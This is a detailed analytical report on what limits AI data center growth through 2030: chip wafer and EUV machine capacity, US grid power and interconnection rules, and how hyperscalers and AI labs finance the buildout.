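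Chips sold in 2025 took about 560,000 packaging wafers to make and account for about 12 GW of IT load, or about 47,000 wafers per gigawatt. At that ratio, 2026 capacity could supply about 22 GW of chips if it averages 85,000 wafers a month. The ratio will change as packages grow. TSMC now makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing ones 9 and 14 times as large. Fewer of the larger packages fit on each wafer, but each holds more computing power.

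### From wafers to gigawatts

The power that a year's N3 output can fill depends on four numbers:

**GW = W × a × n × w ÷ 1,000,000,000**

W is the number of N3 wafers TSMC makes in a year, a is the share that goes to AI, n is the number of AI chips per wafer and w is the power each chip needs, in watts. Taking Nvidia's Rubin as the example, the steps are:

1. **Dies per wafer.** The largest area a machine can print at once is 26 by 33 mm. About 57 dies of that size fit on a round 300 mm wafer, and each Rubin uses two dies of nearly that size, so a wafer holds parts for 28 chips.
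2. **Yield.** Epoch AI puts the share of working dies on advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent. At 65 percent, with another 5 percent lost in packaging, about 17 chips survive.
3. **Other N3 chips.** Each Rubin needs a share of the processors, switches and network chips in its rack, which also use N3. The SemiAnalysis estimate of 700,000 Rubins from a quarter of the phone wafers works out to only 6.4 per wafer. The gap between 17 and 6.4 is large, and low yields on a new design may explain part of it.
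4. **Watts per chip.** Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin needs 55,000 N3 wafers. At 6.4 chips each, that makes 352,000 chips, or about 2,800 W per chip. Blackwell's figure is 2,090 W, so this one is plausible for a larger successor.
5. **Wafers per year.** Holding the rate of late 2025 gives 1.6 million N3 wafers for 2026. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue has since risen from 28 to 33 percent, and total revenue in the third quarter was 41 percent higher than a year before. Output must have grown, even if prices rose too, and 2.0 million is a reasonable upper figure. For 2027, the table assumes 20 percent more.

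| Year | N3 wafers | AI share | AI wafers | Power filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.6–2.0 million | 60% | 0.96–1.2 million | 17–22 GW |
| 2027 | 1.9–2.4 million | 86% | 1.65–2.1 million | 30–37 GW |

Only TSMC's revenue and the size of a wafer are known. The wafer price, AI's share and the number of chips per wafer are analysts' estimates, the watts are inferred from two of those estimates, and the 20 percent growth is an assumption. Patel doesn't specify whether his gigawatt is IT load or facility power. The table counts every AI chip on N3 as a Rubin and leaves out Blackwell, which Nvidia was still expected to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026.

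Two checks suggest that the results are roughly right. If the power that new chips need grows 1.8-fold a year from 12 GW in 2025, it will reach 22 GW in 2026 and 39 GW in 2027. The packaging estimate for 2026 is also 22 GW. Adding Blackwell chips to the wafer estimate would push it above 22 GW, so the lower end of the 2026 range is more likely.

A third check agrees less well. At $17,500 each, Epoch AI's $7.0 billion of processor wafers in 2025 would be about 400,000 wafers, or 33,000 per gigawatt. Patel's figure for Rubin is 61,000 per gigawatt, including some 5-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI counts only the AI chips, so its number should be lower, but part of the difference could be error. If Patel's number is too high, the factories can supply chips for more gigawatts than the table shows.

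Turning a finished wafer into a chip ready for sale takes about ten weeks, and installing the chip takes another one or two quarters. Data centers opening in 2027 will therefore mostly use wafers finished between mid-2026 and mid-2027, which would be enough for about 24 to 30 GW. That would cover the 12 to 24 GW of plans for 2027 that remain after discounting, but would fill only about half of the 50 GW of buildings SemiAnalysis expects.

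### Do ASML's machines cap output by 2030?

Patel expects the limit to move to the start of the chain by 2028 or 2029, when the number of EUV machines will hold back every chipmaker at once. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he derived a ceiling in gigawatts:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin needs 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
2. An N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
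3. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which is about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
4. Chipmakers own 250 to 300 EUV machines. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and up to 100 a year by 2030 brings the total to about 700.
5. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives about 200 GW of new AI chips a year.

The machines for one gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion. Anyone who wanted to build more would therefore gladly pay extra for machines, but more of them could not be made in time.

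Two hundred gigawatts a year is far more than the companies' discounted plans, which come to between 52 and 105 GW over four years. The ceiling matters mainly for larger ambitions, such as Sam Altman's wish to add a gigawatt a week, or if recent growth continues for years. If the power needed by new AI chips kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach 126 GW in 2029 and 227 GW in 2030. That would exceed the ceiling in 2030 even if every EUV machine in the world made AI chips, and in 2029 if half of the machines' capacity went to chips for phones, computers and other products.

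ASML's newer expansion plans raise the ceiling only modestly, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be ones that ASML has already built or could build under its old plans. If output rose to 118 machines in 2028 and stayed there, chipmakers would have about 790 machines in 2030, enough for 226 GW. If output kept growing 30 percent a year through 2030, they would have about 900, enough for 260 GW.

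**Faster machines.** A commenter on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, questioned the figure of 75 wafers an hour. ASML specifies 165 to 220 for its recent models, and user nl, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, calculated that this could raise the ceiling to 400 or 500 GW. Those speeds assume a light dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter, though, and the commenter wondered whether TSMC uses more. Doubling the dose would at most halve the speed, to 83 to 110 wafers an hour, which would still put the ceiling at 220 to 290 GW. Patel said he left out speed improvements for simplicity, so 200 GW is probably too low, although older, slower machines will still do some of the work. TSMC plans to start using ASML's next machines, High-NA EUV, only in 2030.

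**Other foundries.** Customers who can't get enough N3 wafers have begun to use Samsung and Intel, which also make advanced chips. Samsung has won some Tesla designs and a place in Nvidia's data center supply chain. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build, though it insists on operating the plant itself. These options could ease the N3 shortage, but all these factories would need EUV machines from ASML. China is the only possible alternative source of the machines, and Patel expects it to have working ones by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML needed five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production.

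**Older processes.** Chipmakers can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV. The podcast's host suggested using those factories for AI, since they produce many wafers and each might provide only about half as much computing power as a newer one. Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as an early Blackwell chip. Patel answered that raw speed understates the gap, because large models run on hundreds of chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips and a tenth of that between racks, so dividing the work among more, weaker chips slows it down. He said Blackwell can serve some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, with only two or three times the raw speed.

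That example also supports the host's argument. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking. Patel conceded that some of those improvements would work on 7-nanometer chips, and he thought companies might build such chips if computing became valuable enough. The 7-nanometer chips would use more power than newer chips for the same work, a serious drawback wherever electricity is scarce.

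Better chip designs can increase computing power even under a limit on gigawatts. At a rough estimate of 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt of Rubin, 200 GW would provide 440 million H100e, about 34 times what the industry sold in 2025. If designers can keep raising computing power per gigawatt by about 40 percent a year without using more silicon per gigawatt, the computing power sold could grow at that rate even if ASML's machines stopped gigawatts from growing. That would be much slower than today's 2.5-fold annual growth.

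## How much power can be connected in time?

In most hours of the year, US power plants could supply many more data centers than they do now. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that data centers used just over 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 4.8 percent of national demand. National use is therefore about 4,200 TWh, an average of 480 GW, while the yearly peak is around 750 GW. Shortages arise in the few hottest and coldest hours, and on particular parts of the grid. But developers want firm power, which the grid promises to deliver at one place, from a set date, in every hour of the year.

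Data center demand is also very uneven across regions. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) expect six large technology firms to use only about 1 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. But demand from the firms' data centers would equal nearly half of generating capacity in Ireland, 20 to 30 percent in Virginia and under 10 percent in Texas. These ratios are rough because Chen and colleagues used language models to extract the firms' siting plans from documents and news. The Texas figure is surely too low, since it leaves out the campuses that smaller companies build for AI labs.

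### Peak load and reserve margin

Grid operators plan for the peak load, the highest demand they expect in any hour of the year. Plants break down and the wind drops, so operators want more capacity than the peak requires. The excess is the reserve margin:

**R = K ÷ L − 1**

PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic region, aims to have installed capacity 20 percent above peak load, which should leave it short of power on about one day in ten years. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the capacity it secured in July for the year starting in June 2028 gives a margin of only 14.7 percent. The 5.3-point shortfall equals 8.7 GW, which implies a peak load of about 165 GW and installed capacity of about 189 GW. Each gigawatt of data centers added without new plants lowers the margin by another 0.7 points.

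Operators also discount each plant's capacity according to how likely it is to run when the system is under most strain, which gives its accredited capacity. Solar panels add little accredited capacity because demand can peak after dark or in winter, and they provide only 1 percent of PJM's accredited supply. In July 2026, S&P Global counted more than 90 GW of planned US additions for the year, including 51.2 GW of solar and 25.7 GW of storage. Companies planned to add 7.7 GW of gas plants while retiring 6 GW of gas and over 4 GW of coal, a net loss of about 2 GW from plants that can run at any hour.

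### From request to connection

The procedure differs between utilities, but a large user usually goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The developer names the site, the power it needs and the date.
2. **Study.** Engineers model the grid at peak load, including cases where a line or power plant has failed, to see which equipment would overload.
3. **Agreement.** The utility quotes the cost of any new lines and substations, and the developer signs and posts a deposit.
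4. **Construction.** The utility orders the equipment and builds.
5. **Energization.** The site starts to draw power, often in stages as its servers arrive.

The study step is strict because a firm connection has to work in every hour. A few congested hours at one location can therefore limit a site's size for the whole year (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*). The construction step usually takes the longest. According to the same paper, a new hyperscale site takes one to two years to build, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight.

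Gas turbines take about as long to get as power lines. Crosier and colleagues put the lead time at five to seven years. Buyers ordered 70 percent more turbines in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large turbines, had a backlog of about 100 GW in 2026, which is five years of work at the 20 GW a year it was aiming to reach.

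Transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the site, arrive sooner. Small transformers on local networks take 30 to 50 weeks, according to *AI Data Centers Drive Power Demand Surge, Straining Grids and Budgets*, an automated news digest from Particle.news. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for large power transformers at about 128 weeks in mid-2025.

| Item | Time | Source |
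|---|---|---|
| Small transformers | 30–50 weeks | Particle.news |
| Hyperscale data center, construction | 1–2 years | Wu and colleagues |
| Large power transformers | about 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | Wu and colleagues |
| Large gas turbine | 5–7 years | Crosier and colleagues |
| Connection in crowded European hubs | up to 10 years | Wu and colleagues |

Data center developers spend much of a project's timeline before construction starts. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), hyperscalers take 5.3 years from first planning to completion, including 3 years before construction. Other developers take 8.4 years, mainly because they spend 5.7 years before construction.

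### Three forecasts of the shortfall

Bank of America's analysts published the largest estimate of an American shortfall in July 2026. The trade news site Utility Dive reported that they expect the country to need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, while regulated utilities add about 93 GW of accredited capacity. Equity research's *BofA* (2026), an investor-platform summary, explains how the bank calculated the data center part. Its chip analysts forecast 208 GW of new IT load worldwide from 2026 through 2030. The calculation assigns half of that to North America and adds 20 percent for cooling and losses, which makes 125 GW.

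The gap of more than 100 GW therefore includes more than data centers. They account for 125 GW of the 230 GW, only 32 GW more than the planned 93 GW. The rest presumably covers other growth in demand, reserves and the replacement of old plants. The 93 GW also leaves out the independent companies that own most power plants in Texas and many in PJM's territory.

The chip forecast is the other weak point. The discounted company plans for 2027 through 2030, plus the 17 to 22 GW that chip factories could supply with chips in 2026, come to about 70 to 127 GW of IT load. With the bank's other assumptions unchanged, American data centers would need 41 to 76 GW, and the gap would shrink from 137 GW to between 53 and 88 GW.

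Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers, forecasts worldwide data center power demand of 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. These figures describe peak capacity, which operators never use in full. Gartner expects data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026, just under half of what 132 GW would use running all year. It concludes that grid supply will be insufficient but does not estimate that supply. In seven months, it raised its forecast of electricity use in 2030 from 980 TWh to more than 1,200 TWh. Nearly all the growth comes from AI servers, since Gartner expects electricity use by conventional servers to rise by only 1 to 2 percent a year.

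The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, a fifth less than Gartner does, partly because it assumes that shortages of grid equipment and chips will slow construction. It warns that grid limits could delay about 20 percent of new capacity. That percentage refers to the IEA's central forecast for 2025 through 2030, as the title of the underlying chart shows (*Global data centre capacity additions in the Base Case*, IEA, 2025). In that forecast, use rises by about 530 TWh, or roughly 125 GW assuming Gartner's annual hours of use, so about 25 GW could be delayed. The IEA did not apply the percentage to the much longer lists of announced projects, and delayed projects may still be built.

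### PJM

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It buys capacity in auctions, paying plant owners to be available in a future year. Prices rose elevenfold in one auction cycle after another, from the lowest to the highest point of this table, as the reserve margin fell:

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Reserve margin |
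|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 14.7% |

PJM's last two auctions were the first in which the whole region fell short of its requirement. PJM (2026) announced in July that it was 6.8 GW short for 2028, though it said this meant greater risk, not necessarily blackouts. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 0.5 GW, despite the high prices.

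Crosier and colleagues explain part of this weak response. Building a new plant lowers the price a company earns from the plants it already owns, so it may stop building while demand is still growing. PJM also held its latest auction only 23 months ahead, too late for anyone to plan a gas plant, and a price cap limited what builders could earn.

The size of the shortage is in dispute. In April, PJM planned an emergency purchase, called the backstop, of 14.9 GW for large users due by summer 2029, according to Utility Dive. It later tied the target to the 6.8 GW shortfall. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated the purchase could be as small as 0.63 GW, because utilities had cut their unreliable forecasts of large loads.

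Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model for SemiAnalysis and concluded in *Full of Cold Air* that PJM undercounts existing capacity by 3.8 GW. They give two reasons: gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have protected plants against frost since a severe storm in 2022. Counting that capacity would remove more than half of the 6.8 GW. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model and so has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is plausible that PJM undercounts capacity.

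The backstop will do little for data centers due before 2030. PJM now plans to start it in March 2027, and PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) allows new plants to open as late as June 2032. Contracts can last up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per MW per day. At that cap, each gigawatt would receive about $200 million a year, or $3 billion over 15 years.

### Federal rulings on large loads

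The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. Until 2026 it had left the connection of large users mostly to states and utilities. On June 18 it issued orders to six grid operators, finding that their rules for large loads appeared inadequate. As Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* summarizes them, operators must address five matters:

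- faster studies of requests for transmission service
- protection of other customers from the costs, with clearer accounts of those costs
- power plants that share a site with a data center
- new kinds of service for users that can reduce their load
- a way to study new plants together with large users nearby

FERC also approved a non-firm service from the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states. Such a service lets a data center connect earlier if it accepts cuts to its power when the grid is full.

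PJM had proposed a harsher rule, "connect and manage", which would let data centers connect without bringing new generation of their own, but PJM would cut their supply first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan in October on the grounds that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On September 29, FERC had also suspended the backstop for five months to settle questions such as who pays.

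PJM and the other grid operators then filed their answers to the June orders. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM had proposed to study requests from large users and power plants together in a single one-year review. A one-year study would shorten the second step of a connection but would not speed up the delivery of turbines or transmission lines, so the rulings probably matter most where the grid already has spare capacity.

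### Texas

ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority because the Texas grid has few links to other states. It also runs no capacity auction. Plant owners earn money when they sell power, so high prices when power is scarce are their main reason to build.

S&P Global projects that Texas data centers will need 13.5 GW in 2026, up 3.6 GW (35.9 percent) from 2025. ERCOT's record peak demand had reached 91 GW by September 2026. Ascend Analytics' estimate of 120 GW in 2030 would require the peak to rise by about 7 GW a year. Crosier and colleagues cite a forecast of a 175 GW peak in 2032, less than half of the 368 GW that ERCOT had derived from utilities' figures.

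The model in *AI for AI* gives a similar number. Crosier and colleagues start with 55 GW of ordinary demand, growing 3 percent a year, and add 6 GW of data centers annually. To keep the wholesale price at $30 per megawatt-hour, available supply must grow by nearly 8 GW a year. With no new supply, the price would double in ten years. The model ignores outages, weather and congested lines, so Texas would have to build considerably more than 8 GW of solar and wind a year to hold the price at $30.

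Texas builds solar farms and batteries quickly, and its battery capacity passed 14 GW in 2026. New gas plants will take longer. S&P Global expects state programs meant to speed up gas plants to have little effect until 2029, and it expects the same of most new gas capacity in PJM. Across the country, it expects 55 to 65 GW of new gas plants to join the grid from 2025 to 2030. That is twice its forecast from before the AI boom but still less than the country needs.

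A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their load in an emergency. FERC would not let PJM impose a version of this requirement. The main delay in Texas at present is the audit of data center requests, which has held up 6.6 GW of projects, equal to nearly two years of growth at the 2026 pace.

### On-site gas

A developer that can't wait for the grid can install its own generators. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of gas plants announced for American data center sites, but only 56 percent have a target date. Bank of America's analysts found just over 7.5 GW of data center projects with on-site generation under construction and more than 60 GW at earlier stages. Using satellite images, the IEA found that about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to power data centers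 by 2030, mostly in the United States.

The IEA estimates that developers of on-site power plants must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center uses. When a generator on the grid fails, hundreds of others cover for it, but a site separate from the grid needs its own spares. AI servers are also harder to supply because their power draw can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

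The extra cost of generators is modest compared with the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis values 3.8 GW of large gas plants at about $10 billion, or $2.6 billion a gigawatt. With 30 to 70 percent spare capacity, generators for a gigawatt of load cost $3.4 billion to $4.5 billion. Before fuel, that adds 6 to 9 percent to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, which is $50 billion to $60 billion.

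Equipment is the harder problem because large turbines are mostly sold out through 2030, and on-site projects compete with utilities for them. Developers have turned to reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines and take less time to install. Caterpillar, INNIO, Rolls-Royce and Wärtsilä have all expanded production. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster way to power data centers at scale, and most data centers still want a grid connection eventually.

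### Batteries and flexible load

The grid is short of power for only a few hours a year, so a data center that avoids drawing from it during those hours could connect sooner. It can run on batteries, start its own generators or postpone work. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, many of them to smooth sudden swings in the servers' power use. These batteries could also cover a short peak, but they have to recharge afterward and can't replace a power plant during a long cold spell.

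Wu and colleagues simulated every hour of a year for three data centers on a standard test grid to find how large the sites could be without new lines. With fixed workloads, the limit was 4.6 GW. Delaying batch jobs raised it by 21 percent, and sending users' requests to another site raised it by 5 percent. Doing both raised it by 34 percent, to 6.2 GW. The result depends on how much of the work can wait. The model also assumes that the operator knows the whole year's demand in advance, which no real operator does.

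Postponing work costs money when chips are scarce. A gigawatt of IT load holds about 480,000 Blackwell chips, which would rent for around $4.6 million an hour at late November's price of $9.52 per chip. The backstop's top price of $200 million a year for a gigawatt of capacity equals about 44 hours of that rent. A data center that expects to shut down completely for longer than that would save money by buying the capacity, if anyone could deliver it. At the H100's price of $2.74, the break-even point is about 106 hours.

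Energy Central reported that in May 2026 the Department of Energy let PJM curtail data centers and other large users during an emergency. Flexible connections could matter more in the long run. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that, together with better grid equipment, they could allow up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW of projects stuck in queues worldwide to connect. The queues include wind, solar and storage projects, so only part of the 1,600 GW would serve data centers.

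### Can American power be scaled?

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects lithography machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029, thinks the United States can scale up its power supply. The strongest support for this view is that buyers can afford to pay much more for power. Rasgon estimated that electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs $1.3 billion a year. Doubling that would add about 31 cents an hour to the cost of running each Blackwell chip, or about 3 percent of its rental price. Labs could therefore outbid almost any other user of electricity or generators. Boswall and colleagues say many developers have already given up on PJM and are moving elsewhere or planning on-site power.

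Spending more does not shorten every delay, however. Bank of America's analysts wrote that the market "is constrained by where power can actually be delivered". Higher prices free up little existing supply, since a 10 percent price increase cuts electricity use by only 1 to 2 percent.

Large gas generators need an air permit before they run because they emit nitrogen oxides. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran turbines at its first data center without permits, arguing that temporary units did not need them. The county approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, after months of protest and the threat of a lawsuit. Permit problems also contributed to the delay at Oracle's New Mexico campus.

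BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects. These 52 projects total 87 GW. The typical project among the 100 is planned to be 8.7 times as big as anything its developer has delivered before.

Local residents object to data centers because of noise, water use, new power lines and higher bills. Bills are a real grievance in PJM, where the independent market monitor linked nearly half of $63.6 billion in capacity charges over four auctions to data centers (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The data center share is more than $400 for each resident, though many suppliers had fixed their prices in advance and did not pay the auction rate. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay between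 May 2024 and March 2025.

Some local governments and grid operators have temporarily stopped accepting data center projects. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year in August 2025, and several counties in Georgia adopted shorter pauses. Ireland's grid operator stopped most new connections around Dublin for several years, and the country's regulator now requires new sites to provide generation or storage to match their demand. A local ban usually moves a project to another county, but a pause by a grid operator, like the one during the Texas audit, can delay projects across a whole region.

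### A ceiling for the United States

The most new data center demand that the American grid has connected in a single year is about 10 GW, by BloombergNEF's estimate. If utilities repeated that every year from 2027 through 2030 and developers built the on-site gas that the IEA expects, the result would be:

| Route | New facility power, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|
| Grid connections at the record pace | 40 GW |
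| On-site gas | 15–27 GW |
| **Total** | **55–67 GW** |
| IT load at a PUE of 1.2 | 46–56 GW |

BloombergNEF's own forecast is similar, with American data centers growing from 56 GW to 118 GW by 2030, an increase of 62 GW. The on-site figure may be slightly too high for these four years, because some of the gas plants will open in 2026. The grid figure could be too low, because it is based on a record set when requests were smaller, not on a physical limit. Every extra gigawatt that utilities connect each year adds 4 GW to the four-year total.

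After discounting, company plans total 52 to 105 GW worldwide. Bank of America expects half of new capacity to be in North America, while in a BloombergNEF scenario based on chip sales, 64 percent is in the United States. At those shares, the American part of the plans would be 26 to 67 GW, so the power ceiling would constrain only the upper end of that range. In 2027 alone, 10 GW from the grid plus half of the on-site projects now under construction would support about 11 GW of IT load, compared with American plans for 6 to 15 GW.

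## How much can investors and lenders pay for?

For most of the AI boom, the largest cloud companies paid for data centers with money from their existing businesses. In 2026 that money stopped covering the cost at most of them. Operating cash flow is the money a company brings in after paying its running costs, and free cash flow is what remains after capital spending (capex). A company with negative free cash flow has to spend its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

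### Capex has caught up with cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined free cash flow over 12 months fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year before. Capex over those 12 months was about $640 billion, including roughly $125 billion for late 2025. Adding free cash flow gives operating cash flow of about $700 billion, so capex took around 90 percent of it.

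The average hides large differences between the companies:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | about $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | – | $45.2 billion, with finance leases | $18.6 billion |

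Amazon's first two figures come from Moltzen (2026), *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*. Most of the other figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), by the Chinese business news service 第一财经. The first three companies together spent $1.39 for every dollar they brought in.

Alphabet's shortfall was partly temporary, because it included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the purchase of an inventory of TPU chips to sell to customers. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) also reports record capex that quarter. Alphabet raised far more than the shortfall, selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its shares fell more than 12 percent the day after it published the results.

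Meta can also afford its shortfall for now. It holds over $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. But its shares fell 7 percent after the results, and Phillips (2026) concluded in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets".

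Analysts expect the gap to widen before it closes. Arete Research, a London firm that sells research on technology stocks, forecast that the same four companies would spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash (Saxena 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The $1.8 trillion looks low because Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027 alone, which, added to 2026 spending, would leave little for 2028. Arete may have counted from 2027 or left out some spending. If it did neither, the gap will exceed $600 billion unless cash flow also grows faster than Arete expected.

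S&P Global Ratings expects negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, and a recovery by 2029. An unsourced digest, 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), forecasts that cash flow will reach its low point of −$200 billion in 2027. It also forecasts that the cloud companies' EBITDA, their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, will grow 30 percent a year through 2029. These forecasts treat the borrowing as a way to cover two or three years of shortfall, which works only if AI revenue arrives on time.

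### Bonds, leases and private credit

Companies have borrowed several times more for AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, but published totals cover different kinds of debt:

| Amount in 2026 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about $368 billion by late October | bonds from cloud companies and data center developers | Bloomberg |
| $599 billion by November 29 | all AI-related debt, including high-yield bonds, leveraged loans and private debt | 金融界 |
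| over $680 billion by October | debt for advanced computing, public or sold privately to large institutions | Federal Reserve |

The first figure, from 董 (2026), *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, is more than six times the amount for the same months of 2025. The second, from 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), compares with $226 billion in all of 2025. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve leaves out some private placements, so neither of the two larger totals contains the other.

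The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined this financing in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. It found that advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds sold by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Pension funds, insurers and bond funds hold most of them, and many of these investors limit how much they will lend to one company or industry. Advanced computing's share can't keep rising at that pace.

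The cloud companies' earnings have so far kept up with their debt. Since the end of 2024 they have added $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of yearly EBITDA, according to 中财网. That is about one dollar of new debt per dollar of new yearly earnings, which lenders would normally consider safe.

Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle owe less in balance-sheet debt than in other commitments. According to the Federal Reserve's count, summarized in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started. They also have more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses the goods.

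A lease lets a cloud company use a data center without raising the money to build it. Meta owns 20 percent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that together should cost $41 billion. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent from 2028 and 2029. More often, a developer signs a tenant first and then borrows against the rent. The riskiest slices of that debt go to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of through a bank or a public bond sale.

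The $3 trillion overstates the immediate burden because it is a maximum, and some payments fall decades from now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the number from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it is their own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent. Adding the $3 trillion to the borrowing totals would also count some money twice, because developers borrow against the same leases.

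### Chipmakers as backers of their customers

Suppliers of AI chips help their customers borrow by buying shares in them, guaranteeing their rent, or promising lenders a minimum resale value for the chips that serve as collateral. With such a promise, a lender will accept a lower interest rate or lend to a company it would otherwise turn down. Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It takes effect as the leases start, shrinks over 20 years, and pays out only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay.

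Critics call some of these arrangements circular financing. A chipmaker invests in an AI lab, the lab rents computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys the chipmaker's products. The cloud company receives real chips, but some of the chipmaker's sales depend on its own money. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's view that in a downturn these suppliers could lose far more than their balance sheets suggest. Weak AI demand would cut a chipmaker's sales, the value of its shares in its customers and the resale price of the chips, and its guarantees would come due at the same time.

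The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. Based on the Federal Reserve's figures, the sum is about the same, since the seven companies' debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Bank of England warned that joint ventures and circular financing make it hard to see who would bear the losses.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

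Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) uses one buildout to test whether investors will lend as much as AI labs need. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled to a full year) was then under $9 billion. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for the project.

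Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the collateral. The debt has three slices, and Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, supports two of them:

| Slice | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
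|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

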